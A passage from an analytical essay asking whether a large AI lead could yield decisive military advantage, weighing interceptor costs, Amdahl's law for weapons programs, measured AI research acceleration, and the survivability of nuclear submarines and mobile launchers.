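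He also lists reasons for doubt. Making hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors takes know-how that factory workers and engineers have mostly never written down. Like Winter-Levy, he expects rivals to notice a vast missile defense, and with several years' warning they could build more missiles, add decoys or prepare to attack satellites. He accepts that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation. His case depends on the leader being so much faster than its rivals that this advantage is not enough.

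Pimpale also makes an argument about cost in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only 10 cents. The country leading in AI could then add interceptors more cheaply than its rival could add missiles.

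The example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale's forecast in the same article is a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. That would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, not less. Equal costs would still matter a great deal if the leader were also richer.

His figures don't support even a tenfold fall without further assumptions. He looked at two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales took 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent was the cost of revenues, which is what the companies spent making their products and providing their services.

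If AI did all the research and administration for free and production costs stayed the same, the product would cost 31 to 51 percent of what it did before. The cost of an interceptor would fall from $10 million to between $3.1 million and $5.1 million, and the leader would still be losing the exchange. For the whole product to become ten times cheaper, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. For it to become a hundred times cheaper, production would have to become 31 to 51 times cheaper.

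Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of thinking. Engineers plan the manufacturing, check quality and run tests, and the prices of purchased parts include the suppliers' research costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and for tests to prove the device works, spread over very few sales. He expects even larger savings on military products because of their paperwork and the high wages of workers with security clearances.

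This is a good reply, and it makes a fall in cost of more than two or three times believable. However, the star tracker is expensive largely because few people buy it. An order for 10,000 would spread the research cost over many more units and lower the price without AI, and a follower could also place such an order. For the same reason, a factory mass-producing identical interceptors would probably spend a smaller share of its budget on research than Rocket Lab or Firefly does, so free research would save less on each interceptor.

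The follower's costs would probably fall too. Pimpale holds them constant in his price example, but his longer essay assumes that both the United States and China use AI agents throughout their defense industries. If the leader's costs fell tenfold and the follower's threefold, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile about $333,000. The leader would then spend $3 to counter each dollar the follower spent, which is much better than $10 but still unfavorable.

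### Surprise, a stream of weapons, or sheer quantity

Proponents envision at least three routes to victory. Each faces different objections, so evidence against one may not refute the others.

The leader might win with a single surprise. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might give its first owner a large advantage by suddenly producing a "decisive wonder weapon." This route needs the shortest lead, because the leader has to be ahead only once. But the weapon has to work the first time, on a large enough scale, without tests that give it away. In his essay on decisive advantage, Pimpale adds that a weapon which depends on secrecy is useless as a threat, so the leader can benefit from it only by attacking.

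Surprise may also be harder to achieve than it sounds. Pimpale expects early superintelligence to produce mostly things that people already foresee arriving within 20 to 50 years. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one, but he did not know how they would work. A follower could prepare for some of these foreseen weapons in advance, although a general idea of what is coming is not enough to design a countermeasure.

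If the leader kept introducing new weapons, as with the hypothetical drone it replaced every 12 weeks, no single weapon would need to be decisive. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service. The paper warns that no existing institution is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade."

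The submarine in this example belongs to the United States, which could well be the leader. Rapid progress would make the leader's own ships and aircraft obsolete too, and its government would have to keep deciding what to replace. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that human institutions are built for much slower change and would not have time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. The leader could move faster by handing more of these decisions to AI, if it trusted the AI enough. Outrunning adaptation also requires the lead to last, so it is especially vulnerable to theft of the leader's model.

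The leader could also win by producing more. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making millions of interceptors and billions of drones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast such factories could multiply. At present, new factories are of little use without new workers. If robots did the work, the economy could build its own labor force and put much more of its output into expansion. Binder calculates that physical production could then double roughly every year, even with no new technology, and that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

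The fourfold figure applies once the economy is fully automated. Growth is slower before then, because robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and about two more to double again. If it grew at a constant rate over the first four years, a two-year head start would give the leader only about 1.4 times as much electricity as an equally large follower.

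The follower may start out larger than the leader. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. If the follower begins with twice the leader's industry and automates two years later, the leader's fourfold growth would make it only twice the follower's size. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. They also suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain 30 years of technological advantage, so a larger economy might eventually produce better weapons as well as more of them.

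An attacker could also overcome the skeptics' cheap countermeasures by producing far more than the defender. In the earlier invented example, the owner of one missile launcher spent 5 cents on decoys for every extra dollar the attacker had to spend. An attacker that can afford to spend 20 times as much as the defender can overcome that ratio without better sensors. If production doubles every year, it would need a head start of a little over four years. But the follower would see the new power plants and factories going up, and could use those years to automate its own factories, find allies or attack.

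## How much of the weapons cycle faster research can shorten

Proponents assume that a shortage of research labor is what holds up new weapons, and that the leader can turn its designs into weapons in the field. How far either assumption holds depends on where a weapons program spends its time. A typical program has five stages:

1. Noticing a need: someone sees a threat or an opportunity and persuades the government to pay for a response.
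2. Research and design: engineers work out how the weapon will function and how to build it.
3. Testing: they find out whether it works and fix it if it doesn't.
4. Production: factories build enough of it to matter.
5. Training and doctrine: crews learn to use it, and commanders work out how to fight with it.

The stages overlap in practice, and a failed test can force a redesign. Any stage can be the slowest. Research delayed Britain's jamming of the X-Gerät beams in 1940, while production and procurement delayed American jammers in Iraq.

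### Eleven years for a major program, seven months for a drone

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports every year on the Pentagon's most expensive weapons. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 75 major programs. Of these, 43 had reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from the start of the program. Another 17 had not reached that stage and were expected to take an average of 149 months. For the other 15, the date was either unreported or classified.

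These averages cover aircraft carriers, submarines, satellites and other very large projects. They exclude any research done before each program began and the years it can take to equip the rest of the force afterward.

Some of the delay comes from unfinished research. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a faster route for prototyping and fielding weapons, which programs should complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technology, which for most weapons means technology that nobody has demonstrated under realistic conditions. GAO found that many of these programs could not finish the technology in time. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. This evidence favors the proponents, since better research could have finished some of the immature technology sooner.

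Two failed programs had both research problems and other kinds of problems. In November 2025 the US Navy cut its new Constellation-class frigate program from 20 ships to two, after more than five years without a settled design. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, before its head of acquisition recommended canceling it. AI that writes software quickly would surely have helped OCX. But GAO had warned in 2019 that the developers were not acting on user feedback and that unresolved complaints were growing.

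LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000, is at the other extreme. The Pentagon showed it to the public in July 2025, and American forces used it in combat against Iran in February 2026. The U.S. Army puts the interval at seven months, while Stone, Jeans and Roulette of Reuters put it at eight.

Both figures make the program look faster than it was, because they start counting after the drone already existed. Sandboxx, a military news site, puts development and testing at roughly 12 months, which is still about an eleventh of GAO's average.

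LUCAS was quick largely because it needed little research. Its makers modeled it on the Iranian Shahed. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* describes it as most likely an armed version of a target drone that the same company, SpektreWorks, already made for air-defense training. Much of the remaining work was organizational. According to *LUCAS: Rapid Warfighting Acquisition in Action*, the American headquarters for the Middle East created a task force for rapid fielding in September 2025 and a drone squadron in December.

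The program was also small. The squadron had about two dozen troops, and the first production contract was worth $30 million, which would buy 750 to 860 drones at $35,000 to $40,000 each. Russia launched about that many every three or four days in May 2026. Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer, told Aerospace America that it was too early to judge how effective LUCAS had been. In the same article, the political scientist Alexander Downes pointed out that America's adversaries already had such a weapon.

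So a government can cut the cycle by a factor of ten without AGI if it copies a simple weapon and builds a modest number. A follower can do this too. AI researchers could not have saved LUCAS much time, because by copying a weapon the program had skipped most of the stage they would have sped up.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the time for all the other parts unchanged. The rule now known as Amdahl's law applies equally well to a weapons program:

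new time = old time × [(1 − r) + r/s]

Here r is the share of the original time spent on research and design, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that nothing else changes.

Suppose an eight-year program spends 40 percent of its time on research, so r = 0.4, and AI makes that research 100 times faster. The research shrinks from more than three years to less than two weeks, but the whole program still takes 8 × (0.6 + 0.004), or about 4.8 years, which is longer than the First World War lasted.

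The table divides the same program into stages, again with invented numbers, and adds a case in which the leader also halves the time for testing and production.

| Stage | Original time (years) | Research 100 times faster | Testing and production also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Research and design | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Testing | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
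| Training and doctrine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold speedup in research. With research ten times faster, the program would take 5.1 years, and raising the speedup to 100 times would save less than four more months. Halving the time spent on testing and production would save 1.8 years. On these numbers, a leader that already had very good AI researchers would gain more from a better test range than from superintelligence, unless the superintelligence also improved the range.

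A huge lead in research can therefore produce only a modest lead in weapons. Suppose the follower runs the same program with AI that makes its research three times faster. The follower would finish in 5.9 years, about one year after a leader whose research is 33 times faster than the follower's.

The result depends heavily on the share of the cycle spent on research. If research took 80 percent of an eight-year cycle, making it a hundred times faster would cut the cycle to 1.7 years. Weapons that consist mostly of new ideas and software are closer to that case than weapons that consist mostly of steel.

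### Many programs at once

Amdahl's law applies to the length of a single program, but a country can run many at once. A shipyard that needs four years to build a ship can still launch one every month if it has 48 under construction. Similarly, abundant research could let the leader start so many programs that new weapons arrive constantly, even though each takes years.

A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. Suppose the leader fields six new systems a year and the follower can counter four. After three years, the follower has countered 12 of the leader's 18 systems, leaving six without a countermeasure. The number of uncountered systems grows by two a year as long as both sides keep up their pace.

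A rich leader could probably run enough programs to do this. At most 32 of the 75 programs in GAO's assessment had yet to reach initial operational capability. At a little over 12 years each, 32 programs would deliver two or three new systems a year. If faster research shortened them in the same proportion as in the eight-year example, each would take about seven and a half years, and the 32 would deliver about four a year. At that pace, six a year would require about 45 programs. But the leader would have to pay for all the testing and production in a much shorter time, and Pimpale's figures suggest that the savings from free research would cover only part of that cost.

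Running programs in parallel does not shorten the wait for the first weapon. If every program takes 4.8 years, none arrives before then, and it takes 7.8 years to accumulate six uncountered systems. If the lead stayed near Pimpale's estimate of seven months, the follower could put equally good AI to work on countermeasures years before the first of these weapons appeared. The argument is much stronger for weapons like LUCAS, because with one-year programs the six uncountered systems would exist after four years.

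The model understates the follower's difficulty because it ignores the time each countermeasure takes. Suppose the follower completes six countermeasures a year, enough to match the leader's six new systems, but each one takes two years to develop. The follower will then always face 12 fielded systems that it cannot yet counter. To be safe, it has to match the leader's pace and also either respond to each weapon quickly or start work before the weapon appears.

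Skeptics can reply that one countermeasure often works against several weapons. Dispersal, for example, protects against bombs, missiles and attack drones. If each of the follower's four yearly countermeasures worked against 1.5 new systems on average, the four would cover all six and the backlog would never grow.

That standard is easy to meet if the new systems resemble one another, as the German beam systems of 1940 did. The leader would presumably try to choose weapons with different weaknesses. Scattering aircraft over 20 airstrips, for example, does nothing against a new way of finding submarines. But designs that differ only in software, which are the cheapest to multiply, are also the most likely to be defeated by the same jammer or net.

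Variety can also help the defender. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, November 2025) recommends that the United States prepare many different ways of striking back, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, mention that the country has already developed many options that it chose not to deploy. A follower could also prepare many options, and the leader would then have to counter all of them, because the follower would need only one to work. Generous and colleagues admit that this approach could set off a dangerous arms race.

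### What AI has done for AI research

How large s could be is partly an empirical matter, and the best recent measurements come from the AI companies' own research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of AI R&D acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

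METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

Few people expected AI research to speed up this much so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

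The doubling in speed seems to have required far more than twice the research labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the increase by working backward from METR's result. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so the methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need computing power. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. It has to rise further because the easy ideas run out faster. Cotra roughly estimates that twice the progress takes ten times the labor, which fits informal estimates by Anthropic staff that AI multiplies their work by about 12.

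AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. If doubling its progress takes about ten times the labor, doubling progress in weapons research may well take more, because weapons research also requires physical tests with wind tunnels and explosives. However, most of the effect METR measured appeared within a year, and it may keep growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its AI agents finish individual research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing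 the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

In September 2026, OpenAI cautioned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures of research activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. A research project has the same problem as a weapons program, on a smaller scale. When AI does some of the tasks almost instantly, the researchers spend their days on the rest.

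### Is Amdahl's law too strict?

Amdahl's law assumes that work in one stage cannot replace work in another, but the AI companies' experience suggests that people find ways to substitute one for the other. Kwa (2026), a July note by a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half thinking, planning and running experiments. If every piece of research needed fixed amounts of both, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the research, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, far less than the increase Anthropic reported.

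Kwa therefore prefers a model in which code can partly stand in for other work:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers originally spent coding. With β = 0.5 and eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI helps most with the less valuable code. Others at METR disagree because AI tends to write more lines to do the same job, and researchers may produce code they don't need now that coding is so easy.

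Estimates of how much faster research would speed up a weapons program depend heavily on the choice of model. If the parts of the program could substitute for one another as easily as in Kwa's formula, a hundredfold increase in research with a 40 percent share would multiply progress by 100^0.4, or about 6.3. Under Amdahl's law, the same increase would multiply progress by only 1.7.

Weapons engineers can make some substitutions, such as simulating more and flying fewer test missiles, or putting extra design work into making a missile easier to build. They have much less room to substitute for pouring concrete or teaching a tank crew to drive. The right answer for a typical weapon is therefore probably between the two figures, and closer to 1.7 for anything large and complicated.

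### Simulation, laboratories and factories

Proponents expect AI to shorten the physical stages too. Generous and colleagues offer three examples of how far it has already outrun expectations in areas close to weapons engineering:

- Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.
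- The weather model FourCastNet runs up to 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. With computers doubling in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would not have delivered that until 2045.
- AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. That is 160 years of work at the old rate.

These fields were chosen because simulations of similar complexity underlie much of modern weapons design, and because new materials could improve armor, stealth coatings and hypersonic missiles.

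The examples show that s can be very large for particular tasks, but those tasks are all predictions. Someone still has to make each compound, test whether it survives heat and salt water, and learn to produce it by the ton. AlphaFold and FourCastNet were also trained on decades of measurements by biologists and meteorologists. Engineers building a new kind of weapon may have no comparable data for training a model.

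AI works best on problems whose solutions are easy to check. In an example from Generous and colleagues, a team of six experts might spend a year and about a million dollars testing one promising idea for breaking a code. AI can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so a government can afford to try ideas that will almost certainly fail. Generous and colleagues put the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their force in one direction) and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same category. Shaped charges are a plausible candidate, because engineers can simulate them and then fire a few. Undersea detection seems a worse fit, because a computer can check a method against recorded sound, but only a trial at sea will show whether it finds a quiet submarine that is trying to hide.

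Good simulation can still save a lot of time by reducing the number of physical tests. Suppose a missile needs ten rounds of testing. In each round, engineers spend four weeks analyzing the last flight and changing the design, then four weeks building and flying the next prototype. Testing takes 80 weeks. If AI makes the analysis and redesign almost instant, it takes about 40. If AI also simulates the missile well enough to catch half the faults before a flight, five rounds are enough, and testing takes about 20 weeks.

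A robotic laboratory would help most when engineers need many short experiments, such as mixing a thousand candidate fuels, because it can run all night and do many at the same time. It helps less when each test depends on the result of the last one, or when the tests are slow. For example, engineers studying how a rocket motor ages in storage can warm it to speed up the chemistry, but then they have to assume that ten weeks in an oven affect the motor in much the same way as ten years in a bunker.

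Automated factories could shorten production, the longest remaining stage in the table, though how much depends on the weapon. Shipyard workers formally began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues. GAO puts the submarine at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. Robots could speed this up, but the leader would first have to build them and rebuild the shipyard around them. It would do this work once and benefit in every later program, so automated production helps a leader more when its lead is long.

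### What only combat can teach

A simulation can work out the consequences of what its designers know. They know much about how air flows over a wing, but far less about how enemy soldiers will respond to a new weapon. The simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting was informative largely because researchers had reconstructed it from the real battle.

Skeptics can point to two recent examples from Ukraine. Combat exposed the limits of interceptors that their makers had thought ready, and Russia seems to be sacrificing drones to gather data for their guidance systems. If engineers could get this information from a computer, neither side would have to learn it in the field.

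A leader could get some realistic data without fighting its main rival. It could run large exercises, study its allies' wars or use the weapon against a weaker enemy, as the United States did with LUCAS. Any of these might reveal the weapon. It could also simulate thousands of possible enemy reactions and pick designs that do reasonably well against most of them.

The lack of combat data hurts the follower too, because it cannot test a countermeasure against a weapon it has never faced. Once fighting starts, both sides learn from the same battles, and the side with faster research can learn more from each day of fighting. The follower's engineers might need two weeks to understand why a radar failed, while the leader's AI might redesign the jammer overnight. The leader would still have to get the new jammer to the front, which could take hours if only the software changed, but new hardware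 would again have to wait for its factories.

### Slow institutions

The Pentagon makes little use of some simulation tools that already exist. One is the digital twin, a virtual copy of a machine that engineers keep updating with data from the real one. GAO recommends digital twins because leading companies use them to design and test products quickly. It found that few weapons programs were developing twins that fully met its recommended practices, and few were testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated battlefield. Better AI would make these tools more powerful, but program managers would still have to adopt them and trust the results enough to skip a physical test.

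Other delays come from how governments make decisions. American programs usually fix their requirements years in advance, so they risk delivering an expensive weapon that is already obsolete. GAO added in a separate June 2026 report that the budget process makes programs secure long-term funding before the military knows what it needs. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle had been on the faster route for seven years before its managers identified its critical technologies. Most programs in the July assessment also reported staffing trouble and had not replaced people who left.

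The Pentagon announced another set of reforms in November 2025. GAO says earlier reforms with the same goal left the slow, step-by-step approach in place.

Proponents can fairly answer that these delays aren't fixed. LUCAS moved quickly once senior officials wanted it to, and a government that believed it had a brief chance at decisive superiority would have a much stronger motive. AI could also draft contracts, review test data and do the work of vacant positions. But senior officials have limited attention. A defense secretary who can push one cheap drone past every obstacle probably can't do the same for 45 programs at once.

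Generous and colleagues describe defense planning as relying on both the pace of weapons programs and the pace of science, and they expect AI to make the two diverge. If science moves ten times as fast and the defense ministry does not speed up, even the leading country's newest weapons will be out of date when they arrive.

The follower has more control over its own ministries than over the leader's AI. In the eight-year example, the leader's hundredfold faster research shortened the program to 4.8 years. A follower with no AI speedup would still spend 3.2 years on research, but it would also finish in 4.8 years if it did everything else three times as fast.

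## Nuclear forces: hiding, finding and intercepting

A follower with nuclear weapons doesn't have to counter each of the leader's inventions as long as it keeps a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. While it has that capability, the leader cannot safely attack it or threaten anything the follower cares about deeply. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea but only a limited ability to coerce it.

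To remove this protection, the leader would need a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. This is the hardest task for a lead in AI to make possible, because the strike has to work against nearly every weapon at once. If the follower has 300 missiles and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the chance that none would survive is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the leader would need a success rate above 99.96 percent per missile.

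Winter-Levy described two schools of thought on how close to perfect the strike must be. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. The other school, whose view has long been American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Better AI can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what is at stake and who is in charge.

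The leader could practice parts of the attack by following submarines for years, as the US Navy did in the Cold War, and by firing interceptors at test missiles. But it could never rehearse the whole operation against the real targets, because that would look like the start of a war.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the newest ones make very little noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

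*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) examines ways to hunt missile submarines and ways to protect them. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in waters protected by their own ships, aircraft and mines.

One of Stefanick's calculations shows how long a search could take even in these smaller areas. He assumes that five missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometers each, and that the United States knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each area. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometers per hour and detects everything within 10 kilometers on either side, so it searches 200 square kilometers an hour. The two need about 63 days to cover their area.

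That would be enough to find a submarine that stayed still. A moving one may wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found it after t days is

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/63)

This chance reaches 95 percent after about three times as long, or roughly 180 days. Even then, the chance of having found all five submarines is only 0.95^5, or 77 percent. Ten such hunters searching 30 million square kilometers of open ocean for an American submarine would need about five years to reach 95 percent.

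The search time would fall in proportion to the sensors' range. If AI made the hunters' sonar reach ten times as far, the 180 days would shrink to 18. But the hunters would also have to keep track of each submarine they found until they had found the rest, while the other side tried to stop them.

**Sonar against quieting and decoys.** A sonar operator listening for faint sounds has to trade off missing submarines against raising false alarms. A search system that makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 10,000 will produce 100 false alarms an hour. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that if false alarms are too dense, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power. AI can filter noise better, but it cannot recover information the sensor never received.

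Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometers. However, the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away and avoid the ship that sent it.

Decoys make submarines harder to find. A navy can record one of its own submarines and play the sound in a loop from an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water, the high frequencies that might expose the recording as fake fade with distance. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometers, is supposed to imitate a submarine and draw hunters away.

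**Protected waters.** An attack submarine hunting a missile submarine in the defender's waters can itself be found by the defender's sensors. If the attack submarine would take an average of 60 days to find its target, and the sensors would take an average of 20 days to find the attack submarine, there is a 75 percent chance that the attack submarine is found first. Adding sensors raises that chance. The missile submarine can also sail past friendly sensors to expose any submarine following it. The defender doesn't need to hide in its own waters, so it can use active sonar freely.

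**Detecting wakes by radar.** A moving submarine disturbs the water, sometimes all the way to the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along a satellite's path into one sharp image, can see such wakes at night and through clouds. Submarines can respond by going deeper and slower. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites can reliably detect a deep, slow submarine without too many false alarms. Pimpale thinks radar threatens Russian and Chinese submarines more than American ones, because their protected waters are often shallow. But American attack submarines hunting there would also be exposed, and they may need to move faster than their targets.

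**Laser sensing.** A satellite can also shine a laser into the sea and measure the light that comes back, a method called lidar. Pimpale says it can detect submarines down to about 200 meters, even when they aren't moving. The satellite passes over a hull 10 meters wide in less than two thousandths of a second, so by Stefanick's calculation it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit the submarine three times. Clouds block the laser, and over the Taiwan Strait they cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky on average. A fairly weak light at the surface could also create false signals.

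Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. Waiting works better for one patrol area than for several. If five areas were each clear 35 percent of the time, and their weather was unrelated, all five would be clear at once on only about one day in 190. The attacker would need another way to follow the submarines on the remaining days.

**Underwater drones.** Drones could follow submarines that other sensors had found. But a large drone powered by hydrogen and oxygen could travel only about 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers per hour, according to a Chinese analysis that Stefanick cites. It would run out of energy in less than two weeks, and another would have to take over.

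The replacement would have to be close enough to receive a signal. Stefanick assumes a generous communication range of 10 kilometers, so covering 10 million square kilometers of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical, but his conclusion depends partly on price, and a leader with automated factories might be able to build that many. If the drones could signal over 20 kilometers, 25,000 would be enough, but the submarine could hear their louder signals more easily.

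### Could a large lead in AI expose them?

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. One of his main reasons is that both sides will probably improve their sensors and data processing at about the same time, and that new equipment is easier to use near home than in an enemy's waters. Pimpale accepts that this may be right if the two sides keep pace with each other, but argues that AI could put one side many years ahead.

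Pimpale thinks the leader would have to combine sonar, radar, lidar and drones to make the oceans transparent, because no single sensor would be enough. He thinks it could build this network in two to four years. He expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years, even with AI doing most of the design. If both projects began at the same time, existing submarines would be exposed for one to five years before the new class arrived. Decoys, deeper patrols and extra sensors in home waters would take much less time, so the exposure would last that long only if those measures failed.

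Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, is more confident that the submarines will stay hidden. Sanchez examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a real threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. This is evidence against relying on any of the technologies now under discussion to find submarines, but a superintelligence might invent a sensor that nobody has considered.

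Some Chinese articles make far bolder claims. Asia Times reports that one AI-based system would supposedly cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI caution that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the target submarines. Even a 5 percent survival rate might not make an attack safe. If ten submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 40 percent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

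Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in March that public information about China's underwater drones and its Transparent Oceans initiative was limited, and that his own conclusions were tentative.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks. Satellites can see trucks much more easily than they can see submarines, so Pimpale considers destroying these missiles the most achievable part of a first strike. His account draws on *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025) by Thomas MacDonald, a researcher now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

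Satellites have become much cheaper even without AGI. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares France's early SPOT satellites, which cost $200 million each, with today's SkySats, which cost less than $5 million and show objects in far more detail. Launch costs fell from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket.

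Frequent images matter because the launcher keeps moving. According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers per hour could go up to 20 kilometers in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. If satellites passed every three minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometers. If each warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere within 13 square kilometers, an attacker would need about 100 warheads with 30-minute passes and one with three-minute passes. In practice, roads would narrow the search.

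Driving faster is a good countermeasure because doubling a mobile launcher's speed quadruples the area it can reach in a given time. Speed also helps after the attacker has fired, even if the launcher is under continuous observation. At 40 kilometers per hour, it could travel almost 7 kilometers during a missile's ten-minute flight. The attacker would need about 11 warheads to cover the launcher's possible locations, unless it could redirect them in flight.

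The defender can also hide the roads. Pimpale describes a series of moves in which each side responds to the other:

| Attacker's sensor | Defender's countermeasure | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional radar images | Move launchers only between satellite passes | Less freedom to move |
| Continuous radar coverage | Cover roads with metal mesh that blocks radar | Months of work at most; mesh also blocks phone and GPS signals |
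| Cameras that look down through the mesh | Add opaque fabric | Awkward on public roads |
| Lasers that detect engine exhaust leaking out | Sealed tunnels, electric launchers or decoy trucks | Major construction, new vehicles or extra crews |

The first countermeasures need little technology and could be ready before the attacker finished its satellites. The later ones are expensive, and Pimpale argues that even a successful defender would lose much of what made the launchers useful, because they would no longer roam the country's roads but sit in a costly network of tunnels that the attacker could bombard.

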